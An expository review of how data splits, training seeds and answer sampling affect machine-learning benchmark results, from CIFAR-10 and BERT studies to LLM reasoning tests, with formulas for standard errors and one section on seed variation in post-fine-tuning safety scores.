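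*State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) uses a win-rate threshold of 0.6 and treats 0.75 as strict, but it counts wins across tasks, so its thresholds are not comparable with those for wins across runs. It repeats the analysis with lenient and strict thresholds, which is a useful way to deal with their arbitrariness. On its ten benchmarks, more than half of the claimed leads failed at least one of three tests, even with any one threshold set to the most lenient value tried.

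### The case for fixed test sets and shared splits

Most benchmarks come with one fixed split. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) explains that the archive fixed the split of its datasets so that others could reproduce results exactly. A deterministic algorithm should give the same score on the same split, so a different score means someone has made a mistake. If every team drew its own splits, a slightly lower score could come from either a bug or an unlucky draw. The paper treats the fixed split as a minimum check and does not discourage researchers from pooling the data and splitting it again.

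A shared split also makes comparisons fairer, because some splits are easier than others for every method. When Raste and colleagues trained several algorithms on ten splits of bicycle-rental data, every algorithm had its lowest errors on the same three splits and its highest error on the same one. They therefore recommend using the same training and test sets for all the algorithms in a comparison.

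This also works with many splits. A researcher can draw 20 splits once, publish them, and train every method on all 20. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing methods this way.

A more serious objection is that random splits test a model only on data like its training data. Gorman and Bedrick argued for random splits in 2019, after finding that they rank language-processing systems differently from standard splits. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020), however, reports that random splits consistently overestimate performance on new data, by somewhat more than standard splits do. It recommends collecting more varied test data or, failing that, making the training and test sets as different as possible. Using more random splits makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this overestimate.

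### Cross-validation and benchmarking variance in 2026

Cross-validation means repeatedly splitting the data, training on one part, testing on the other and averaging the scores. A common rule of thumb is to stop once each example has been in a test set once, which takes five splits if each test set is a fifth of the data. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) tested whether further splits are worth the computation. They took small samples from large public datasets and used the rest, 244,912 images of tissue or 600,000 reviews, to measure almost exactly how good each trained model was.

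They express the benefit as a sample gain. A gain of 5 means that averaging over the splits leaves as little evaluation noise as a single split with a test set five times larger. In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio derived a variance formula for repeated splits with the same form as the one above, and suggested that ρ is roughly the share of the data used for testing. By that estimate, if 20% of the data is used for testing, 20 splits would reduce noise as much as about 4 independent ones, and no number of splits would reduce it more than 5 independent ones. In the 2026 experiments, 20 splits reached gains of up to about 11 on real data. In simulations with 200 splits, the gain was about 5 for ridge regression, a simple linear method, and 15 for a method that uses random features.

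The old approximation is too pessimistic because models trained on different splits often get different examples wrong, even where their test sets overlap. After three to five splits, a researcher can measure how strongly these errors correlate and estimate whether more splits would help.

Eve and colleagues also compared 20 different splits with 20 retrainings on one split, using the same amount of computation for each. In simulations with 100 training examples, averages over different splits had a standard deviation 1.7 to 2.0 times lower than averages over retrainings. Retraining ridge regression on the same split has no benefit, because its training has no randomness and produces the same model 20 times.

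Extra splits still helped when the hyperparameter search was repeated on every split, as the ideal estimator does. With grid search, the gain from 20 splits rose from 6.8 to 14.2 for a small neural network and fell slightly, from 4.3 to 3.8, for an ensemble of trees. These gains concern only the noise from finite test data, so they don't measure how much the trained models vary in quality.

More splits also helped to rank methods. With 400 training images, a single split correctly ranked two image classifiers with a true gap of 3.6 points 72% of the time, and 20 splits always did. For a gap of 0.3 points, the ranking was correct 46% of the time with one split and 70% with 20.

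One comparison shows that the best method can depend on whether the criterion is the average or the number of wins. After training on 3,000 reviews, BERT had a slightly higher mean accuracy than a related model, XLM-RoBERTa, which sometimes failed badly. When XLM-RoBERTa did not fail, it was usually better, and it won most single-split comparisons. BERT had the higher accuracy in 24% of repetitions with a single split, but it had the higher average in 56% of repetitions with 20 splits, which included more of the failures. A rule based on the probability of outperforming would favour XLM-RoBERTa, because such a rule counts a disastrous run the same as a narrow defeat.

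Getting the order right is easier than proving it. Eve and colleagues applied a significance test designed for overlapping splits to 14 comparisons of image classifiers with a real difference. In nine of them, the test on 20 splits never detected the difference in 50 repetitions, and even the best detection rate was only about 30%. The test divides the average difference by its standard deviation times

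√(1/K + test size/training size)

where K is the number of splits. With a test set a quarter the size of the training set, the expression under the root is 0.30 for 20 splits and can never fall below 0.25, so even an unlimited number of further splits would raise the test statistic by only about 10%. Detecting these differences reliably would take more labelled data.

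## Image classifiers and BERT: when retraining gives a different model

In most of those pipelines, changing the data split changed the score more than changing the seed did. The seed is much easier to exploit, though, because anyone can rerun a program with new seeds until the score looks good. Choosing the run with the best score gives a better model only if the differences in score reflect differences in quality.

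### Picard's search through 10,000 seeds

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a 9-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 with each of the first 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. The mean accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The worst seed scored 89.01% and the best 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Training for twice as long with 500 seeds raised the mean to 90.70%, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points and a gap of 1.27. Accuracy had stopped rising by the end of the longer runs, but it still varied between seeds.

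Picard lacked the resources to train from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, so he fine-tuned three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.37 to 0.46 points, depending on the network. According to Picard, reviewers at selective conferences accept a half-point improvement on ImageNet as a reason to publish.

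These gaps depend on the number of seeds as well as on the spread of the scores. In a normal distribution, the best and worst of 10,000 draws typically lie 7.7 standard deviations apart, compared with 6.1 for 500 draws, 4.5 for 50 and 3.1 for ten. Multiplying these distances by Picard's standard deviations gives about 1.8 points for the 10,000 seeds, 1.2 for the 500 and 0.45 for the 50, very close to the observed gaps. A normal distribution therefore produces the extreme seeds that Picard calls "black swans" when enough seeds are tried.

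Few researchers search for lucky seeds on purpose, but Picard worries that researchers select them by accident through trial and error. Each time someone changes a detail of the code and retrains the model, the score varies by chance, even if the change is useless. The best of 20 useless changes will on average score 1.87 standard deviations too high, or 0.37 points if the standard deviation is 0.20. Reviewers then select again by favouring high scores among the more than 10,000 papers that the major computer-vision conferences receive each year. Picard believes that the published methods work but that many of the gains are overstated. The experiment shows that this could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Authors can avoid the problem by rerunning the final version with new seeds and reporting the mean.

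### One test set and the distribution behind it

Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Keller Jordan (not the Jordan of the earlier bootstrap study) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), with 60,000 CIFAR-10 runs at each of four training lengths. After 64 passes through the training data, the mean accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves and looked for lucky seeds on the first. If a seed had produced a better network, that network should also have done well on the second half. The best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of runs led by roughly 0.26 points on the first half, assuming normally distributed scores, but by only 0.02 points on the second.

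A network's mistakes on different images are almost independent of one another. For example, networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two errors are unrelated, a network should get both images right in 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of the runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. A test score therefore behaves like the total of thousands of coin flips, each with its own bias. A lucky run got more of these particular images right by chance, and that luck would not carry over to new images.

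So there are two different variances. One is the variance of the score on a fixed test set. The other is the variance of the true accuracy, meaning accuracy on the practically endless supply of similar images from which the test set came. Jordan proves that the first overestimates the second on average, and gives an unbiased estimate of the second:

true variance = n/(n − 1) × [ variance of the test error across runs − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ]

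Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the fraction of runs that get image i wrong. The sum is the variance that independent coin flips would cause. Any excess must come from real differences in quality, meaning that some runs are better or worse on many images at once. For the fully trained networks, independent coin flips would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed one was 0.149. The true spread is therefore √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points, or 0.033 using unrounded values.

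| Training | Runs | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet, 100 passes | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Retraining gives a different network. Two fully trained CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds disagree on about 5% of the test images but are almost equally good.

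Jordan goes further and argues that this noise is unavoidable. The argument rests on a regularity that other researchers had found in 2021: if between 30% and 40% of the networks call certain images cats, then between 30% and 40% of those images really are cats. For tasks with two classes, Jordan proves that this implies

variance on the test set ≈ error rate / (2n)

provided that the true variance is small. With an error rate of 5% and 10,000 test examples, the standard deviation is 0.16 points, and nobody needs a second run to find that out. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it matched the observed spreads almost perfectly.

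Someone who only wants a good CIFAR-10 classifier can therefore train once and stop. But if they are comparing two methods, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.149 × √2 = 0.21 points, even if all the variation is coin-flip noise. So Picard's advice to average over seeds holds, although the explanation that some seeds are better does not. Ten runs are far too few to apply Jordan's estimate here, because the true variance is only about 5% of the observed variance, and distinguishing such a small excess from zero takes about 3,000 runs.

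Jordan did not reanalyse Picard's networks. The first row of the table shows that differences between briefly trained networks can be real. But accuracy in Picard's longer runs had levelled off, so most of the spread in their results was probably also noise from the test set.

### BERT-large, where some runs are really worse

The last two rows of the table come from fine-tuning BERT on MRPC, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-large looks about three times as unstable as BERT-base on the test set of 1,725 pairs, but it is ten times as unstable in true accuracy.

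This affects whether a researcher should train several models and keep the best. For BERT-base, the top 15% of seeds on the validation data were only 0.09 points better than average on the test data, so choosing a seed this way mostly overfits the validation data. The best and worst BERT-large runs differ by more than 15 points of test accuracy, and a run that does well on the validation data usually is a better model, so keeping the best one makes sense. In a comparison of methods, however, the whole search still counts as one run, as it did for the Atari agents.

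*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) covers more tasks, with five seeds each. It reports variances that correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on RTE and 3.6 on COPA, but only 0.3 on QQP, a much larger dataset. Small test sets account for some of the variation on RTE and COPA, but determining how much would require an estimate like Jordan's. No seed was best across tasks, including 42, which many programmers use by habit and some believe is lucky.

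### One hundred copies of BERT

All the variances so far concern new data of the same kind as the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested models on a different kind of data. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, where the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. All copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

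On MNLI's own evaluation data, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails when the subject and object trade places, since "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

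Coin flips cannot explain such a range, because they would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points even with only 100 test sentences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many solutions that are equally attractive to a network like BERT, some of which rely on the shortcut more than others. Sentences that contradict the shortcut are rare in ordinary training text, so these solutions get nearly the same training score, and each run ends up with one of them by chance.

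### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently outside that distribution.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people an infected person infects per day and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Case counts from this period determine only the growth rate. If it is 0.3 per day, β could be 0.4 with D = 10, or 1.3 with D = 1. Both pairs fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair predicts that about 40% of the population will be infected at once at the peak, and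 the second predicts about 3%. A program that fits both parameters will return a pair near its starting point.

Retraining can reveal underspecification because some runs fail and others do not. Some flaws in the data instead push every run towards the same mistake. For example, if doctors have drawn ink marks around suspicious skin lesions, the highest-scoring model will use the marks, and every run will fail on unmarked photographs.

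D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation in several fields:

- **Photographs.** They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4, and the ordinary score gave almost no clue as to which networks would cope. A larger model pretrained on 300 million images also varied, by 1.9 points on low-contrast images against 0.1 on normal ones. Its 30 runs used three different kinds of starting weights for the last layer, though, so the seed was not the only change.
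- **Text.** They pretrained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a sentence-similarity task, all 100 models did about equally well. But the correlation between a model's gender associations for a profession and the actual share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, so the 100 copies with shared pretrained weights probably understate the variation.
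- **Medical images.** The evidence here is weaker. Ten models that detect eye disease varied more on a type of camera they had not seen in training (p = 0.007, allowing for the smaller test set). Ten models for skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain this for three of the four types tested, and the fourth had a p-value of 0.03.

Jordan's results are similar to the findings on photographs. The 1,000 ImageNet networks had a true spread of 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object and about 0.18 on two other collections of unusual images. A network that did well on sketches was no better than the others at recognizing objects in odd positions and settings. Repeated training gives nearly the same accuracy on images like those in the training set, but accuracy on other images depends more on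 chance.

A small error bar over seeds on a benchmark is therefore correct, but it describes only that benchmark's distribution. The researcher also has to test every run on the other data, because the benchmark spread does not show whether the spread there will be a quarter of a point, as with sketches, or 66 points, as with swapped subjects and objects.

### Repeated pretraining

Most published work on BERT used a single set of pretrained weights, so its conclusions might have applied only to that one run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT-base 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the text. Each run took about 4.5 days on 16 specialized processors. Accuracy on a test of which person a pronoun refers to was steady at 62.6 ± 1.2%. Gender bias on the same sentences, measured as the correlation between the model's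 choices and real employment figures, ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed.

Sellam and colleagues also needed error bars that cover both the seeds and the test examples. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples the 25 pretraining runs and the test examples separately, and repeats this 1,000 times. When it compares two methods that start from the same pretrained models, it uses the same resampled runs and test examples for both.

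"The MultiBERTs: BERT Reproductions for Robustness Analysis" applied its bootstrap method to a remedy for gender bias, which is to train on extra text with the pronouns swapped. Continuing the training of each of the 25 models on such text lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Pretraining 25 new models on it from the beginning lowered the correlation to 0.19. The p-value for this apparent further improvement was 0.005 when the bootstrap resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when it resampled only the 60 occupations in the test, and 0.13 when it resampled both. The small number of occupations was just as much of an obstacle to confirming the improvement as the variation between seeds.

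Researchers have since repeated the exercise with language models that generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tasks was mostly consistent across seeds, but two of the ten largest models were clear outliers, and both had spikes in training error. With two outliers in ten runs, the 95% interval for the outlier rate is 3% to 56%, so a laboratory that trains only one model of this size cannot count on a typical result.

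Even models with similar accuracy often chose different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical answers) and found about 0.5. At a score of 0.5, on questions with four equally popular options, models trained with two different seeds would give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

Some abilities are entirely present in one run and absent in another. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that on certain tasks, scores across seeds form two separate groups, as they did for PPO on the pendulum. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked how well the models in the 50 runs could continue a repeated sequence of numbers as training progressed. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it. All ten models with 160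 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned it, but at different points in training.

Differences between training runs can mislead anyone who studies how abilities depend on model size. Suppose the chance that a model learns a task rises from 30% at a small size to 100% at a large one. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 70% chance of seeing the small one fail and the large one succeed, and may wrongly conclude that the ability appears suddenly at the larger size.

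### Stable averages and unstable tasks

Repeated runs are scarce for models with more than a billion weights, and their results seem to conflict. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, even when the order of the training data was fixed, though one common benchmark, HellaSwag, was relatively stable. By contrast, *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs of a model with 1.6 billion weights.

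Differences in what each study varied and averaged explain much of the disagreement. The three stable runs shared the first 90% of their training and differed only in the data for the last 10%. Their standard deviation of 0.1 is also for an average over ten tasks, in which variations in individual tasks partly cancel. On one set of science questions, the three runs scored 75.1, 73.9 and 73.8. Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the 95% interval goes from 0.05 to 0.6.

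*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model with 3 billion weights benefits from training on an artificial language before real text. The gain in average score was similar across three seeds, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The effect on a grammar test varied more, from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single seed could have shown either harm or benefit. All these models are small compared with the leading ones of 2026, and the spread between seeds may be different in larger models.

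### A speech model in 2026

A current speech-recognition model shows the same pattern as the 100 copies of BERT. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned the model, which has about 2 billion weights, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They did this six times from the same starting weights, with a different seed each time. On new audiobook recordings, the share of wrongly transcribed words differed by only 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seed. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by 8.57 percentage points, and the seed that was best on audiobooks was the worst on Common Voice.

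The seeds also changed how well the model worked for different groups. On a separate test, the error rate for Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual interval, which comes from resampling the recordings for one trained model, was only 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues checked whether the variation across seeds could be noise from the test set by enlarging their test of accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The resampling interval for the ratio between the worst and best group became nine times narrower. The standard deviation across seeds would also have shrunk if noise from the test set had caused it, but it stayed almost the same (1.27 before, 1.22 after).

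The seed mattered less when the training data was larger and more varied. With 460 hours of recordings, changing the seed affected 23 of 30 fairness measures more than a 2.7-fold change in how strongly the model compresses sound did. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, this was true of only 6. These estimates come from six runs of one family of models, but a version with about 8 billion weights showed the same contrast between audiobooks (0.06 points) and Common Voice (2.66 points) over three seeds.

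Like McNemar's test, an interval computed over test items compares two trained models, not the procedures that trained them. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), increasing the fine-tuning data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error by 1.0 point with seed 42, and the interval of 0.1 to 2.0 excluded zero. With three new seeds, the average error was about 4% whatever the amount of data.

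### Stability at other settings

Stability across seeds can also disappear when the hyperparameters change. The learning rate of 0.5 in Jordan's main CIFAR-10 experiment gave the highest accuracy and the smallest spread of all the rates tried. Doubling the rate raised the standard deviation on the test set only from 0.148 to 0.168, but increased the variance in true accuracy fivefold.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the scale of the starting weights, a hyperparameter that makes all the weights larger or smaller, unlike the seed, which determines the individual weights. They trained a 9-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds at each scale. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although the networks learned the training images almost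 perfectly in every case. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made hardly any difference.

With a standard, well-tuned training recipe, accuracy was 94.2% and the scale no longer had an effect. The changes in this recipe included a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights.

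## Language models on small reasoning tests

A language model usually gives different outputs when it processes the same prompt repeatedly, whereas a trained image classifier gives practically the same output each time for the same photograph. The language model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), drawing each one at random according to probabilities it calculates for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and higher values make less probable tokens more likely to be drawn. Models that reason at length write thousands of tokens before they reach a result, so one early draw can lead to a different solution.

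"Seed" can therefore mean either the answer seed, which starts the random draws when a finished model answers the test questions, or the training seed, which starts the random choices during training and so determines which model comes out. The same model can take the test with 64 different answer seeds, but each new training seed requires training another model.

Papers often vary only the answer seed. For example, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to check each step of its own reasoning, and its average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 41.2% to 48.4%. They report the accuracy of single answers and the share of questions that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. They acknowledge that these results come from one training run with a fixed seed, because a run took about five days on 16 graphics processors.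 The repeated answers do not show whether a second training run would also gain seven points.

### Claimed gains under one protocol

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much the answer seed matters. They evaluated nine open models 20 times each on tests that included AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and AMC 2023 (40 easier ones). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst evaluation, because the score on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers can't have a true standard deviation above 50/√30 = 9.1 points, and none in their main results exceeds 9.0. Even 5 points is a lot in a field where papers announce gains of a few points.

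The papers that Hochlehnert and colleagues examined used from 1 to 64 answers per question, at temperatures from 0 to 0.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated the models with the same software and hardware, ten answer seeds on the small tests, and the best sampling settings for each model. The table covers five models that other teams made by further training one baseline, a small DeepSeek model, with reinforcement learning. The baseline scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The 95% intervals were calculated from the published means and standard deviations using Welch's method.

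| Model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 ± 5.1 | −1.0 ± 4.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 ± 6.1 | 0.4 ± 5.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 ± 4.9 | 1.7 ± 5.5 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 ± 4.3 | 4.7 ± 4.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 ± 5.5 | 8.0 ± 4.5 |

The 10 to 15% gains reported for the Open-RS models did not reappear. Hochlehnert and colleagues credit only DeepScaleR with robust gains across the tests. Some improvements from another kind of training, in which a model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model, were much too large to be noise. OpenThinker, a model with 7 billion weights trained this way, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024, against 12.3% for its baseline, and 26.0% on AIME 2025, against 7.3%.

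Two of their arguments are weaker than these results. They note that the improved models' scores lie within the range of the baseline's individual evaluations, and take this as a sign that the improvements are not significant. But an average over ten evaluations has a standard error about a third as large as the spread of single ones, so it can lie well inside that range and still be clearly higher than the baseline's average. They also infer from the smaller gains on AIME 2025 that reinforcement learning overfits to the older test. FastCuRL's gain was 2.9 points smaller on AIME 2025, but the interval on that difference is about ±6, so there may be no real drop. The evidence is better for LIMR, which started from a different baseline, gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and lost 0.9 on AIME 2025.

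### Questions and answers in one formula

The intervals in the table cover only the randomness of the answers to these particular questions. To see what that leaves out, let pᵢ be the probability that a model solves question i. One answer scores 1 or 0 and has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the average of K independent answers has a variance K times smaller. If A is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the N questions of the test, then

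variance for these questions = A / (N × K)

For a claim about other questions of the same kind, the choice of questions adds variance as well. If Q is the variance of the pᵢ from question to question, then

variance for new questions = Q / N + A / (N × K)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller of Anthropic, also splits the variance into differences between questions and differences between a model's answers to the same question. Asking each question more often reduces only the second part.

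Suppose a test has 30 questions, and a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Then pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.09 for every question, so A = 0.09. The average accuracy is 0.5, and every pᵢ differs from it by 0.4, so Q = 0.16. The table gives the resulting standard errors in percentage points.

| Answers per question | For these 30 questions | For new questions of the same kind |
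|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| 32 | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 7.3 |

With 32 answers to each of 30 questions, the model writes 960 answers. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 1.6, which would be correct for new questions only if the model had answered 960 different questions once each. With 30 questions, the standard error is actually 1.0 for these same questions and 7.4 for new ones.

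The benefit of repeating questions depends on how much they vary in difficulty. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives Q = 1/12 and A = 1/6. Four answers per question then halve the variance for new questions, and unlimited answers cut it by two thirds. On a test of 30 questions, unlimited answers would lower the standard error from 9.1 to 5.3 percentage points. An extra answer to the same question reduces the variance as much as an answer to a new question only if all questions are equally difficult for the model.

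Real tests behave much like the worked case. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.7 points on AIME 2024 with 16, 32 and 64 answers per question. These figures apply only to that year's questions. In the re-evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model scored 52.3% on the 2024 competition and 39.0% on the 2025 competition. If each year's score has a standard error of 7.4 points, two years typically differ by about 10 points, so chance could explain this fall. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) also found large differences between competition years from 1983 to 2025, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems.

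One answer per question is enough to estimate the total error, but not to separate the part due to the choice of questions from the part due to randomness in the model's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) could separate the two on a mathematics test where it had 1,000 answers to each of 500 questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, it had one answer per question and could estimate only the total.

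The repeated answers must also be independent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, asked models each question 16 times with the same answer seed, and repeated this with 16 different seeds on three tests. For the smallest model, the average stopped changing after the first answer in 37 of the 48 combinations of seed and test. In those cases the other 15 answers were mostly copies, so a paper that averaged all 16 would report K = 16, but its average would be only as precise as a single answer. With a new seed for each answer, averages over 32 answers were generally within about a point of averages over 64.

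### Adding the training seed

For a claim about a training method, let T be the variance of a model's underlying accuracy from one training to the next, and R the number of trainings. Then

variance for new questions = T / R + Q / N + A / (N × K × R)

This assumes that a lucky training run raises the chance of a correct answer equally on all questions. If retraining also changes which questions the model can solve, as it did for the image classifiers and BERT, part of that variance also shrinks with more questions.

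Suppose retraining changes the accuracy in the worked case with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one training run and 32 answers per question, the standard error for these 30 questions rises from 1.0 to 2.2 points. For new questions, it rises only from 7.4 to 7.6. Training is therefore the largest source of uncertainty for a claim about this one competition, but the choice of questions matters most for a claim about such problems in general.

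Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, measured all three sources of variation on AIME 2024. Their method, CANON, doesn't use the correct answers. It samples 32 solutions to each problem, takes the most frequent answer, and trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that has been shown a solution with that answer. When the model was tested with 32 answers per question, changing the answer seed gave standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points. Four training runs with different seeds scored 46.0, 46.2, 42.6 and 44.6, a standard deviation of 1.7, which includes some answer noise. The method gained 12.1 points, and resampling the questions gave an interval of 5.3 to 19.8 for that gain. This implies a standard error of about 3.7 from the choice of 30 questions, larger than the variation from either kind of seed.

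A gain of 12 points is large enough to survive all three, but a smaller one may not be. After training on problems from another competition, CANON scored 2.8 points higher than a rival method on AIME 2024, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.7. That interval is based on one training run of each method. If each method's score varied by 1.7 points across training runs, the interval would widen to about ±5 points around the difference and include zero.

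On larger tests, scores can vary more with the training seed than with the choice of questions. In the Greek-language study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned a model three times, changing only the training seed, and tested each version on 1,000 questions at temperature 0. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4. The researchers put the error from sampling 1,000 questions at ±3.4 and the variation from training at roughly twice that. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, as its size suggests, the standard error is about 1.7, and the standard deviation across trainings is about 2.5 times as large. With only three trainings, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7, but even its lower end is above the standard error.

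The low score seems to be a partial failure rather than ordinary scatter. With that seed, the model omitted the requested final answer line in 41% of cases, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Other properties barely changed, as all three models reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning was 132 to 152 words long. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had been comparing training recipes by single scores, and they withdrew five conclusions after this experiment. The one accuracy effect they kept, a difference of 6.9 points, is based on 15 separately trained models.

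### Safety scores after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests, even when the new training data is harmless. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two sets of about 15,000 ordinary instructions, with five training seeds for each combination. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, and another model judged which ones they fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one of the datasets, the share of requests fulfilled (the harmfulness score) ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

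The models in this comparison apparently answered at a temperature of 0.7, so part of the range comes from answer noise. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, answer noise has a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and it alone would typically spread five scores over less than 5 points. Retraining probably accounts for much of the rest. But this is the largest of many gaps that Fraser and colleagues looked at, and which gap is largest depends partly on chance.

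Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four combinations, so one training run per combination would have been enough to notice the problem, but not to judge a remedy. If a safer way of fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.75 in one run, the choice of seed could easily account for the whole improvement.

### Clustered questions and paired models

Many tests contain groups of related questions. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

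SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups of [ Σ within the group of (sᵢ − s̄) ]² )

Here n is the number of questions, sᵢ the score on question i and s̄ the average score. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling. Accounting for this raised the standard error for Anthropic's models on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

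Miller also recommends pairing two models' scores by question. In the example with evenly spread difficulty and no answer noise, each model's scores have a variance of 1/12. If the correlation between the models is 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12. (The paper gives 1/9, an arithmetic slip.) A test then needs about 730 questions, not the paper's 969, to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power, and 30 questions are far too few by either figure.

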